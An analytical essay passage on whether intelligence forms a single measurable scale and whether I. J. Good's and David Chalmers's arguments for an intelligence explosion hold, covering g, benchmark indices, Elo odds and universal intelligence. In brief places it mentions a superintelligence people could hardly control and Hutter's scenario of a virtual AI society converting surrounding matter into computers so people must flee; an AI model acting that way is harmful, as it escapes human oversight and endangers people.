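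This formula gives every system a single number, but the weights are still a matter of choice, because they depend on the length of the shortest program, which varies with the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a contrived choice of language can bring any computable system close to the top score. They also proved that no system dominates any other across all computable environments, because for every system, however foolish, some environment rewards exactly what it does.

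The proof supports Pinker, but it applies just as well to a person and a beetle. If it ruled out calling one system more intelligent than another, it would rule out calling a person more intelligent than a beetle. People care about a much smaller set of environments than the proof covers, and a person does better than a beetle in nearly all of them. In their version of the objection, Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that people have a wider range of abilities than today's narrow systems on almost any plausible measure. But they deny that anyone can turn such judgments into a precise score, because for any formula that gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally plausible one would give a very different result.

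Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence and offered an example instead. He imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. He then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, all able to work with copies of themselves. Aaronson thought that almost anyone would call this group superintelligent. Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", and cited Einstein's proposal for a world government. Pinker also argued that speed is little help in searching the vast space of possible theories. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that space even without the extra speed.

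Aaronson is right about the meaning of the word. The faster Einstein has all of Einstein's abilities and more time to use them, so he ranks above the original however those abilities are weighted. He might still give poor political advice, as the real Einstein did. The example doesn't show that AI development is heading towards anything similar, and Aaronson didn't claim that it does. He regarded that as an engineering question that nobody knew how to answer.

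### Kelly's missing ladder

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, took the objection further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium. He compares the scale of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Biologists now draw a branching tree instead, because every living species comes from an equally long line of survivors. Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale. He says no scientific evidence supports any such ranking and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

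That conclusion is too strong. A system that did everything people do, and did it better, would be smarter than humans in a clear sense. Kelly needs a further reason to think that no such system will exist. He argues that engineers cannot optimize everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will always perform worse than specialized ones. He adds that machines as a class outdo people in speed, strength and precision, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

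Such trade-offs hold when resources are fixed. An engineer on a fixed budget must choose between a fast vehicle and a strong one, but with ten times the budget may improve on both. A data centre can use millions of times as much power as a human brain, so Kelly's argument does not rule out a machine that is worse than specialized machines at each task but better than people at all of them. A general system can also call on specialized ones, as a language model does when it uses a calculator. Kelly himself concedes in his comparison that machines taken together can exceed people, and an intelligence explosion could come from many cooperating machines as easily as from one.

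Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney gave a more recent version of the objection in 2026, after Altman announced that the singularity was under way. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes them as saying that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Riemer and Peter think that people overlook this because the systems talk like us, which makes it easy to imagine a mind catching up with ours. This is a fair warning against judging a system's abilities by how it talks, but a machine could still surpass people at every task without developing its abilities the way we do.

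### From the mouse to Einstein

Critics who mention a ladder usually mean a scale of intelligence like the one Yudkowsky described in essays from 2008. He complained that people imagine a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a much longer line, with a mouse far to the left, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and plenty of room to the right. Bostrom printed a similar scale in *Superintelligence*. The warning is that an AI might spend decades below the human range and then pass through it so quickly that people would have little time to react.

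The warning follows only if mice, people and machines can all be placed on one scale. The distances between them must also be meaningful, because a ranking alone doesn't establish that Einstein is "close" to the village idiot. And machines must move along the scale roughly as animals do, reaching a mouse's abilities before a physicist's. AI has not developed in that order. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no program could reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph.

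In chess, at least, we can judge how wide the human range is by how long machines took to cross it. They took thirty years to go from club player to champion: Mac Hack entered tournaments against amateurs in 1967, and Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Progress in mathematics was much faster. Language models had trouble with school arithmetic in 2020, and by 2025 they were reaching gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Yudkowsky and Bostrom may therefore be right that the human range is narrow for some abilities but wrong about others, and a single scale of intelligence can't show this difference because it gives the human range only one width.

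People in the AI industry use similar scales. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. School grades are useful for children because most children acquire abilities in much the same order. No grade describes GPT-4, which could discuss contract law but often miscounted the letters in a word. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell addresses part of this mistake in a talk summarized in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), where she calls it a fallacy to suppose that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a person's. She also lists as a fallacy the belief in "pure" intelligence, separate from the goals, biases and limitations of any particular agent.

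### The general factor in people and other animals

Pinker returned to the subject in an open letter to Scott Alexander in September 2026. He objected to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans and then superintelligence. Alexander replied publicly that the critics are factually wrong to see intelligence as a set of separate abilities. He says that people, other animals and AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

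For people the evidence is very strong. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest, and later researchers found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests. They summarize it with a general factor, usually called g, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the correlation between the scores. One common way to estimate it is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. If n tests all correlate with one another to the same degree r, this sum accounts for a share

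(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

of the total variance. Ten tests with correlations of 0.4 give 46 per cent, which is typical of human intelligence tests. Ten unrelated tests would give 10 per cent.

Pinker accepts that g exists and compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful number for a car but does not explain how the car moves. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, also from 2022, he called g irrelevant to AI because it measures differences within the narrow human range. The writer Richard Hanania suggested to him by email that people who had heard many bad objections to g may have been misled into thinking of intelligence as a real scale that extends across species and to machines.

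A general factor doesn't have to come from a general ability, even in people. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that one would appear if each test drew on a random sample of many independent mental processes, because any two tests would share some of them. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues obtained the same pattern from a model in which separate abilities strengthen one another during childhood. Good reading, for example, helps a child learn history. In both models, g is a useful summary but doesn't correspond to any single thing in the brain.

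The evidence from other animals is weaker than Alexander suggests. He cites a study of primates by Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011), who searched the scientific literature for reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food. They corrected for scientists studying some species much more than others. Across 62 species, all five measures were correlated, and species with larger brains had higher combined scores. This is good evidence for a rough order among primates, though it rests on counts of published observations, not tests.

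Alexander also says that Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) extended a similar result to birds. They gave 36 species two tests of self-control. In one, an animal sees food inside a transparent cylinder and must reach around to the open end instead of pushing at the front. Species with larger brains tended to do better. But both tests measure self-control, so they cannot show that memory, social skill and tool use are correlated.

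Alexander adds that rats have a g-like structure, and researchers have reported the same for mice. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found a general factor that accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. The factor would be expected to account for about 20 per cent even if the five tasks were unrelated, so 38 per cent corresponds to correlations of only a little over 0.2. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations between cognitive tasks from many animal studies and found an average of 0.185, which they called relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. Kelly was wrong to say that no evidence supports any order, but the evidence does not support ranking all animals on a single scale.

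### One factor in language models

For AI, Alexander relies on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They applied principal component analysis to the published scores of about a hundred language models on standard benchmarks in factual knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, far more than g does in people. This figure is for the whole set of benchmarks, although Alexander describes it as 80 per cent of the variance on any benchmark. Within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training.

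The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a larger and more varied collection of tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores one half when C equals D. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link them. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 then comes out at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167.

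The method assigns each model a single capability number from the start, so the index cannot be evidence that one number is enough. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch's Greg Burnham tested this and found a large general component and a second component. The second distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude models, many of which were in the first group.

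All this is strong evidence that language models improve at many things together, but it is less clear that the models share a general ability. The models in Ruan's sample differ greatly in size and training, and larger models with more data do better at nearly everything. Similarly, height, vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly among children between four and sixteen, because all three increase with age, but this would not show that height and vocabulary are forms of one ability. Companies also copy one another's methods and train their models on much the same text, so the models are not fully independent of one another.

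Alexander can accept this explanation. He suggests that AI intelligence depends on model size and training data, much as he thinks animal intelligence depends on the number of neurons. Whether a shared cause works through one ability or fifty hardly matters for a forecast. If more computation and data have raised all the scores so far, the next, larger model will probably score better on all of them too. Alexander's claim that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 in every way can also be true without a general factor.

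A single factor can account for all the differences among AI models without ranking every model against people. Suppose that successive models score (2, 2, 1), (4, 4, 2) and (8, 8, 4) on three abilities, so that their scores all rise in proportion. A person who scores (3, 5, 6) does not fit this pattern. The second model beats this person at one ability and the third at two, so neither model is more intelligent than the person in every respect. But if the scores double once more, to (16, 16, 8), the next model beats the person at all three.

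Epoch could calculate an index for people by testing them on its benchmarks, but the result would be hard to interpret because the formula assumes that the same benchmarks are difficult for everyone. An ordinary adult would fail graduate-level physics questions that a current model answers easily, but would do well on some visual puzzles that the model gets wrong.

Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes a test on which some newer models did worse than older ones. The test, by Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues, measures how well a system finds the pattern behind a sequence and predicts what comes next. The result doesn't undermine Alexander's comparison of GPT-6 with GPT-2, which are many years of progress apart, but it suggests that the ranking of models released within a few months of each other may depend on the choice of test.

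### Supersized machines

Alexander's other reply draws on *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Ben Garfinkel and eight co-authors that pretends to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. Each of its seven arguments mimics a familiar argument against superintelligence. One of them is that size has no single meaning. As Alexander retells it, some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, and a snake may be many feet long but only a few inches high, so it would be naive to call any machine "bigger than a human". By this reasoning, we could not call even a cruise ship bigger than a human.

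The parody refutes the argument that because intelligence has many dimensions, nothing could be more intelligent than a person. Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless fails for this reason. Pinker's inference from many goals and environments to "no omnipotent superintelligence" is also doubtful unless he means to rule out only omnipotence, which few defenders of the hypothesis claim.

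But the comparison with a cruise ship works only because a ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person. Geometry and the density of materials also tie length, volume and weight together, and no similar law connects theorem proving with reading a face. The parody could not show that AI will be like a cruise ship and not like a snake. It also does not refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that every total score is arbitrary. Nobody can say exactly how much bigger a snake is than a person without first choosing between length and weight, and claims that a machine will be a thousand times more intelligent have a similar problem.

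### Whether the gaps are closing

If machines overtake people at everything, the choice of weights will no longer affect the comparison. Alexander expects this to happen. He agrees that present systems are "spiky", far better than people at some things and worse at others. He argues that if they keep improving, they should eventually pass people even at what they are relatively bad at.

Alexander's prediction that AI will surpass people in every ability holds only if each ability keeps improving until it passes the human level. Alexander grants that progress will level off at some point, and different abilities may level off at different heights, some of them below the human level. The date when AI surpasses people in everything depends on the slowest ability, so an average such as Epoch's index can rise for years without bringing that date closer. To test the prediction, researchers need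 to follow the tasks on which people still do better.

The ARC tests do this for one kind of reasoning. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first of them in 2019, using coloured-grid puzzles that most people find easy. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and by 2026 the best models solved nearly all. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a third version, in which a player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. People could solve every game, while the best model scored less than 1 per cent. Six months later the foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent under its standard conditions.

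These gaps have closed quickly, which counts in Alexander's favour. But companies work hardest on weaknesses that a famous test has exposed, and after each success Chollet and his colleagues found another weakness. The evidence for Alexander's view would be stronger if people spent a long time looking for tasks that ordinary adults can do and the best systems can't, and found hardly any. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will keep finding such tasks. They expect humans to keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from brains.

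People also disagree about what belongs on the list. In the Noema article *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to defining superhuman AI as a system that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, because she thinks human intelligence is much more than performing tasks. If she is right, a machine could outperform people on every test and still lack part of what we mean by intelligence. That would matter a good deal to how people understand themselves, but less to Good's argument, which only requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines.

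An intelligence explosion could begin while AI still lacked many human abilities. A system that was clumsy with its hands and poor at judging a stranger's mood might still do every part of AI research better than the people who now do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a system that is superhuman in some areas and deficient in others is much more likely than a superintelligence that surpasses us in virtually everything. They do not claim that such a system would be harmless or slow to improve. Their objection counts against plotting "intelligence" on the vertical axis, and a defender could answer it by plotting a measure of AI research instead.

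## What would "a thousand times more intelligent" mean?

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could hardly keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". In the same post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he claimed that AI is kept from greatly surpassing people everywhere by "no longer intelligence" but know-how, plumbing and experimentation. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected replies from politicians, academics and campaigners. Most of them argued about whether to pause AI development, and none asked what quantity would be a thousand times greater.

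The AI researchers Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011) used the same figure fifteen years earlier in their essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. They wrote 1H for human-level general intelligence and were willing to call a rise to 1,000H an explosion even if it took a century. They admitted that no precise and objective measure of general intelligence extends beyond people, but thought a common-sense understanding would do.

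Some critics deny that all minds can be ranked by intelligence. Even if they are wrong, such a ranking would show whether a machine is smarter than every human, but not how many times smarter.

### Rankings and ratios

Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which. On the Mohs scale, talc is 1, corundum 9 and diamond 10. The scale is ordinal, meaning its numbers give only an order. Diamond is several times as hard as corundum in laboratory tests, although 10 is only 11 per cent more than 9. Length is on a ratio scale, which has equal units and a true zero, so a plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. Celsius temperature has equal units but an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees isn't twice as warm as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

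IQ describes only where a person stands among other people, so it can't be meaningfully multiplied. Test designers set the average at 100 and each standard deviation at 15 points. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, the highest among the 8.3 billion people alive would be about 195. An IQ of 100,000, a thousand times the average, would describe someone too rare to appear in any imaginable population, and it wouldn't measure what that person could do.

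The choice of scale also determines how fast something seems to grow. Suppose engineers build one machine a year, and the machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some test. The table adds two other scales, the base-2 logarithm of the score and 4/(4 − that logarithm).

| Machine | Test score | Logarithm | Third scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 2 |
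| Fourth | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Fifth | 16 | 4 | infinite |

All three scales rank the machines in the same order. Intelligence grows exponentially on the first scale, rises by one unit a year on the second, and becomes infinite in the fifth year on the third. On the first scale, the fourth machine is eight times as intelligent as the first machine, and on the third it is four times as intelligent. The second scale is logarithmic and the first machine scores zero on it, so the ratio is undefined.

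The third scale is contrived, since it has no room for a sixth machine. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) gives an example without this defect. Chess has a best possible strategy, so we can measure a program's skill, I, from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If skill rises steadily and reaches 1 on a certain date, nothing explodes. If we measure skill as 1/(1 − I) instead, it goes to infinity on that date, although the program plays the same games. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that gains 0.001 on it is only slightly better than before. That judgment is sensible for chess, but it relies on more than a ranking. If we have only a ranking, neither "explosion" nor a critic's claim that growth will be slow has a fixed meaning until somebody names a unit.

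### Thirty-three million times

Thorstad asks defenders of the singularity hypothesis to explain their unit of intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. Defenders who accept it would have to say what they mean by intelligence and why more of it should bring godlike powers, given that the computers of 2022 had no such powers.

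Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, and he cites evidence from five fields. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the computing power used in each field with the results. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. It cut the error in temperature forecasts made three days ahead by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. It added 6.7 points out of 100 to the accuracy of protein structure predictions, though this figure comes from only five programs. At the oil company BP, it raised the success rate of exploratory offshore drilling by 43 percentage points, after a correction for the best sites running out.

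In all five fields, computing power had to grow exponentially for results to improve linearly. Chess shows why. If each player always has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million.

But some of these measures could not have grown exponentially for long, however much computing power increased. A drilling success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, and a forecast error cannot fall below zero. How fast forecasts appear to improve also depends on the measure. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while the weather service's computing power grew by about 48 per cent a year. If both trends continued, the error would reach zero in about 2070. Thorstad counts these data as a linear gain. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the error, however, the same data show hyperbolic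 growth, and accuracy would become infinite when the error reached zero, which nobody should expect to happen.

### What an Elo point is worth

Elo ratings are a better test of the argument because they have an exact meaning. A player who is rated D points above an opponent should score on average

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The odds in the stronger player's favour, E/(1 − E), are therefore 10^(D/400). Every 120 points double the odds, and every 400 multiply them by ten.

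A linear gain in Elo therefore means an exponential gain in odds. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs improved by an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019, so their odds against any fixed opponent doubled about every 3.2 years. Go programs gained 84 points a year, which doubled their odds every 17 months. In 2021 the best chess program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3,547, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Stockfish's rating is 23 per cent higher, but the odds in its favour are about 46 to 1. This comparison is rough because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents. "A thousand times better than Carlsen at chess" could mean odds of 1,000 to 1, which is a lead of 1,200 points.

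This answers part of Thorstad's argument. He infers that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, then exponential growth in intelligence would need faster than exponential growth in computing power. That is correct if intelligence follows the logarithm of computing power, as Elo ratings do, but wrong if intelligence is measured by the odds. Ten times the computing power multiplies the odds by about four, so the odds grow roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. The odds therefore grow less than proportionally, but they still grow exponentially when computing power does, at a slower rate.

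Thorstad also asked defenders of the singularity hypothesis for a measure that has grown exponentially. A chess engine's odds of winning are one such measure, but they do little to support the hypothesis, because Stockfish cannot design a better Stockfish and most intellectual work has no opponent to beat. For anything broader than a game, defenders still need to answer his questions about what grows and why its growth would matter.

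### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious candidate is the measure in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence*. It is a weighted sum of the total reward a system can expect in each computable environment. An environment's weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that generates it, and the total reward in any one environment never exceeds 1.

This score is precise, but it does not suit Wang's claim. It cannot exceed 1, so nothing can be a thousand times as intelligent as a person unless people score below 0.001. Nobody knows what people score, because no program can compute K. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical system that no computer could run. A score of zero also doesn't mark the absence of intelligence, because even a system that acts at random collects some reward in environments that reward every action.

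The weights cause more trouble. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts for only 1/1,024 as much. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, yet these environments hardly affect the score. The ability that matters most to Good's argument is designing better AI, and an environment that tests it presumably needs a very long program. A system could therefore become vastly better at AI research while its score barely changed. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this justification.

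The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter consider this a small problem because any such machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program to K. A few extra bits hardly affect a measure of an environment's complexity, but ten bits change the environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. The choice of machine, which has nothing to do with anyone's intelligence, could therefore in principle produce a factor as large as Wang's.

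Leike and Hutter showed how to choose a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment where any departure from one approved routine brings zero reward for ever. With a bad enough choice, even AIXI can score close to the minimum. They call the score "entirely subjective". Their machines are deliberately perverse, and sensible ones would give more similar scores, but nobody has found a natural machine that everyone should use.

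### Learning efficiency and task length

Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. As Thorstad summarizes it, the definition takes into account the system's prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. This gives "a thousand times" a natural meaning. If one system needs 10,000 practice games to learn a new card game and another reaches the same standard after ten, the second has learned a thousand times as efficiently.

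On many tasks, though, people already learn from too few examples for a thousandfold improvement to be possible. A person can often work out the rule of an ARC puzzle from three examples, and no machine could learn it from a thousandth of that. The measure may also miss the abilities that people worry about. Language models train on trillions of words, whereas a child may hear a hundred million by adolescence. A model could outperform people in every profession and still learn less efficiently than they do, unless we count evolution as part of human experience. Chollet's definition is a reasonable account of what we admire in a quick learner, but an explosion in what machines can do might barely raise their intelligence as he defines it.

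METR's time horizon is based on task length, which is easier to multiply because hours form a ratio scale. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 320 minutes, and a thousand times that would be more than two and a half years of full-time work. But task length is the time skilled people need to do the task, so there is no obvious human horizon for a machine to exceed a thousandfold.

### Faster or more intelligent

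Loosemore and Goertzel illustrate 1,000H with a machine that starts with high-school physics and discovers relativity within a day. For this example, they assume that the machine's only advantage is thinking a thousand times faster. (Einstein left school in 1896 and published special relativity in 1905, so at a thousand times his pace it would take about three days.) They count both faster and deeper thinking as greater intelligence, and they consider speed easier to achieve.

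Hutter separates speed from intelligence. He imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world, whom he calls insiders, and ordinary people watching from outside. If engineers speed up the insiders and their world by the same factor, the insiders notice no change, except that the outside world, if they can see it, seems to slow down. If the speed-up is hyperbolic, the insiders live through an endless future before a fixed date on our calendar.

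Outsiders see the virtual world run faster and faster. For a while they can record it and replay it in slow motion, but eventually it becomes too fast for their equipment. Perfectly compressed information also looks like random noise. Hutter therefore doubts that outsiders could recognize what they saw as intelligence.

If engineers use the computing power to run more minds instead of faster ones, each mind remains as intelligent as before, though a larger society may make more inventions a year. The society might even be more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems to be compared with an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and its quality. If engineers speed up the minds but not their surroundings, the minds can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions. Even this improvement may have a limit, because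 there is only so much to learn from a fixed amount of information.

Hutter concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, and he asks in what sense intelligence has exploded if nobody inside or outside the virtual society can observe it. This puzzle arises only if the society keeps to itself. If the insiders sent out new medicines and machine designs, outsiders would notice how quickly these arrived, even if they couldn't follow the reasoning behind them. They would also notice Hutter's other scenario, in which the virtual world turns more and more of the surrounding matter into computers and people have to flee. He also grants that a limit on intelligence need not limit its consequences, because a tiny advantage may decide which competing agents survive.

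### Stating the claim in effects

Defenders can avoid most of these difficulties by describing what the machines would do. Loosemore and Goertzel do this in part when they explain 1,000H as making discoveries and inventions at a thousand times the present human rate. That explanation doesn't require anyone to say how much more intelligent people are than mice.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* measures the explosion in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of its software. It estimates that AI systems working on software alone could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, and that better chip technology could add about 6 more. Effective compute is an input to intelligence, and performance can grow much more slowly. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, a thousandfold increase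 in computing power multiplies the odds of winning at chess by only about 65.

Research output is closer to what defenders care about, but it also needs a unit. Counting discoveries raises the same problem as Kurzweil's milestones, because somebody has to decide how many minor results equal relativity. Time is a better unit. If AI systems do in one year what human researchers would have done in ten, research has become ten times as fast, and nobody has to weigh individual discoveries. A factor of a thousand would mean a millennium of human research every year. That claim is clear, but it can't be checked directly, because nobody knows what people would have discovered by 3026. Smaller factors on familiar problems are easier to test. For example, researchers could measure how long it takes to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard.

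Rescaling does not affect a claim of this kind, because a year is the same length however intelligence is scored. But the claim is narrower than Wang's. A laboratory that did AI research a thousand times as fast would not necessarily be a thousand times better at persuasion or war, and defenders would have to argue for each of those separately. A claim about "every field" would need a separate figure for each field, and in some, such as noughts and crosses, no improvement is possible because people can already play perfectly.

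## Would a more intelligent designer set off an explosion?

Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that improves on its designers. Even if everyone agreed on how to measure intelligence, this would not follow, and seeing why requires no data on the pace of AI research.

### The gap in Good's argument

Good's reasoning takes seven steps, if we include one that he left unstated and Chalmers supplies (step 4).

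1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People will have designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So that machine can design a machine better than itself.
6. The better machine can design one that is better still, and so on.
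7. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

The steps up to 5 look secure at first. People managed to build the first machine, so a better designer should manage to build something better. Step 6 needs the extra assumption that each machine is also a better designer than the last, which is presumably what Good meant. By definition the first machine designs better than people do, but the second might be better than the first at chemistry and no better at designing machines.

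Even with that assumption, step 7 does not follow. Suppose people score 100 on the agreed scale, the first machine 110, the second 115 and the third 117.5, with each gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but no machine reaches 120, because the gains always add up to less than 20. Steps 1 to 6 are all true in this example but there is no explosion, so the argument is invalid.

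The example shows only that gains may shrink too fast, and some shrinking gains still add up without limit. The series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually passes any number, though it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. At one generation a minute, that would take less than nine days. Steady gains can also fail to produce an explosion if the generations get longer. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a tenfold increase takes 25 generations. If the first generation takes a year and each one after it takes twice as long as the one before, the increase takes over 33 million years. Good's passage doesn't mention the size of the gains or the time between them.

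In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers recounts a parody of Good's argument that a teacher suggested at one of his talks in Berkeley. The parody defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, partly because a pupil's brain can take in only so much. Chalmers notes that a defender of Good can say AI design is different. That may be true, but the case for an explosion then depends on a difference that Good's argument doesn't include.

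### Chalmers's version

Chalmers breaks the argument into three premises: there will be AI (human-level machines), AI will lead to AI+ (machines more intelligent than any person), and AI+ will lead to AI++ (superintelligence).

Chalmers defends the first premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce a person's behaviour, and that the simulation would be AI. The philosopher John Searle denies that such a simulation would have a mind, but this doesn't affect the premise, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it with foresight. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Nobody exists to notice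 the planets where it failed, so we can infer little about the odds from our own existence. Chalmers then agreed to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

Chalmers bases the second premise on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. He expects machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. If emulation came first, he thinks it would probably help researchers find an extendible method.

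Good's gap lies in the third premise, and Chalmers fills it with the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. To see what this adds, let D(I) be the intelligence of the best system that a designer of intelligence I can create. Good's steps require only that D(I) is greater than I. The shrinking example meets that requirement at every level below 120, with

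D(I) = (I + 120)/2.

The proportionality thesis says that if one designer is b times as intelligent as another, its best design is also at least b times as intelligent:

D(bI) ≥ b · D(I), for every b greater than 1.

The shrinking example breaks this rule. A designer at 110 is 10 per cent more intelligent than one at 100, but its best design scores 115, only 4.5 per cent more than the 110 that the designer at 100 can build. If the thesis holds and people at 100 can build a machine at 110, that machine can build one at 121 or higher, the next can build one at 133.1 or higher, and the nth machine scores at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ. The 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. If a hundredfold increase is enough for AI++, the argument is now valid.

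Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. He needs a scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" means something, and he accepts that the argument could fail on a logarithmic scale. He also needs a separate premise about time, and suggests that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than a brain.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, objected that a series of ever smaller increases would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had ruled out such a series by definition, because a machine counts as the next in his sequence only if it exceeds its designer by at least a fixed amount, δ. That is correct, but a definition can't make such machines possible. The remaining doubt is whether the sequence continues, rather than whether it leads to AI++, and Chalmers agrees that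 this depends on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on the thesis, because he thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it.

All three premises also carry the condition "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that this exempts anything that may get in the way. Chalmers defines a defeater more narrowly in his paper, as something that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. If the machines lack the capacity in the first place, Chalmers is wrong. He admits that the line is blurred for resources. If every generation needed ten times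 as many chips as the last, a defender could call the shortage a defeater, while a critic could say that proportionality had failed.

### Turing and the average person

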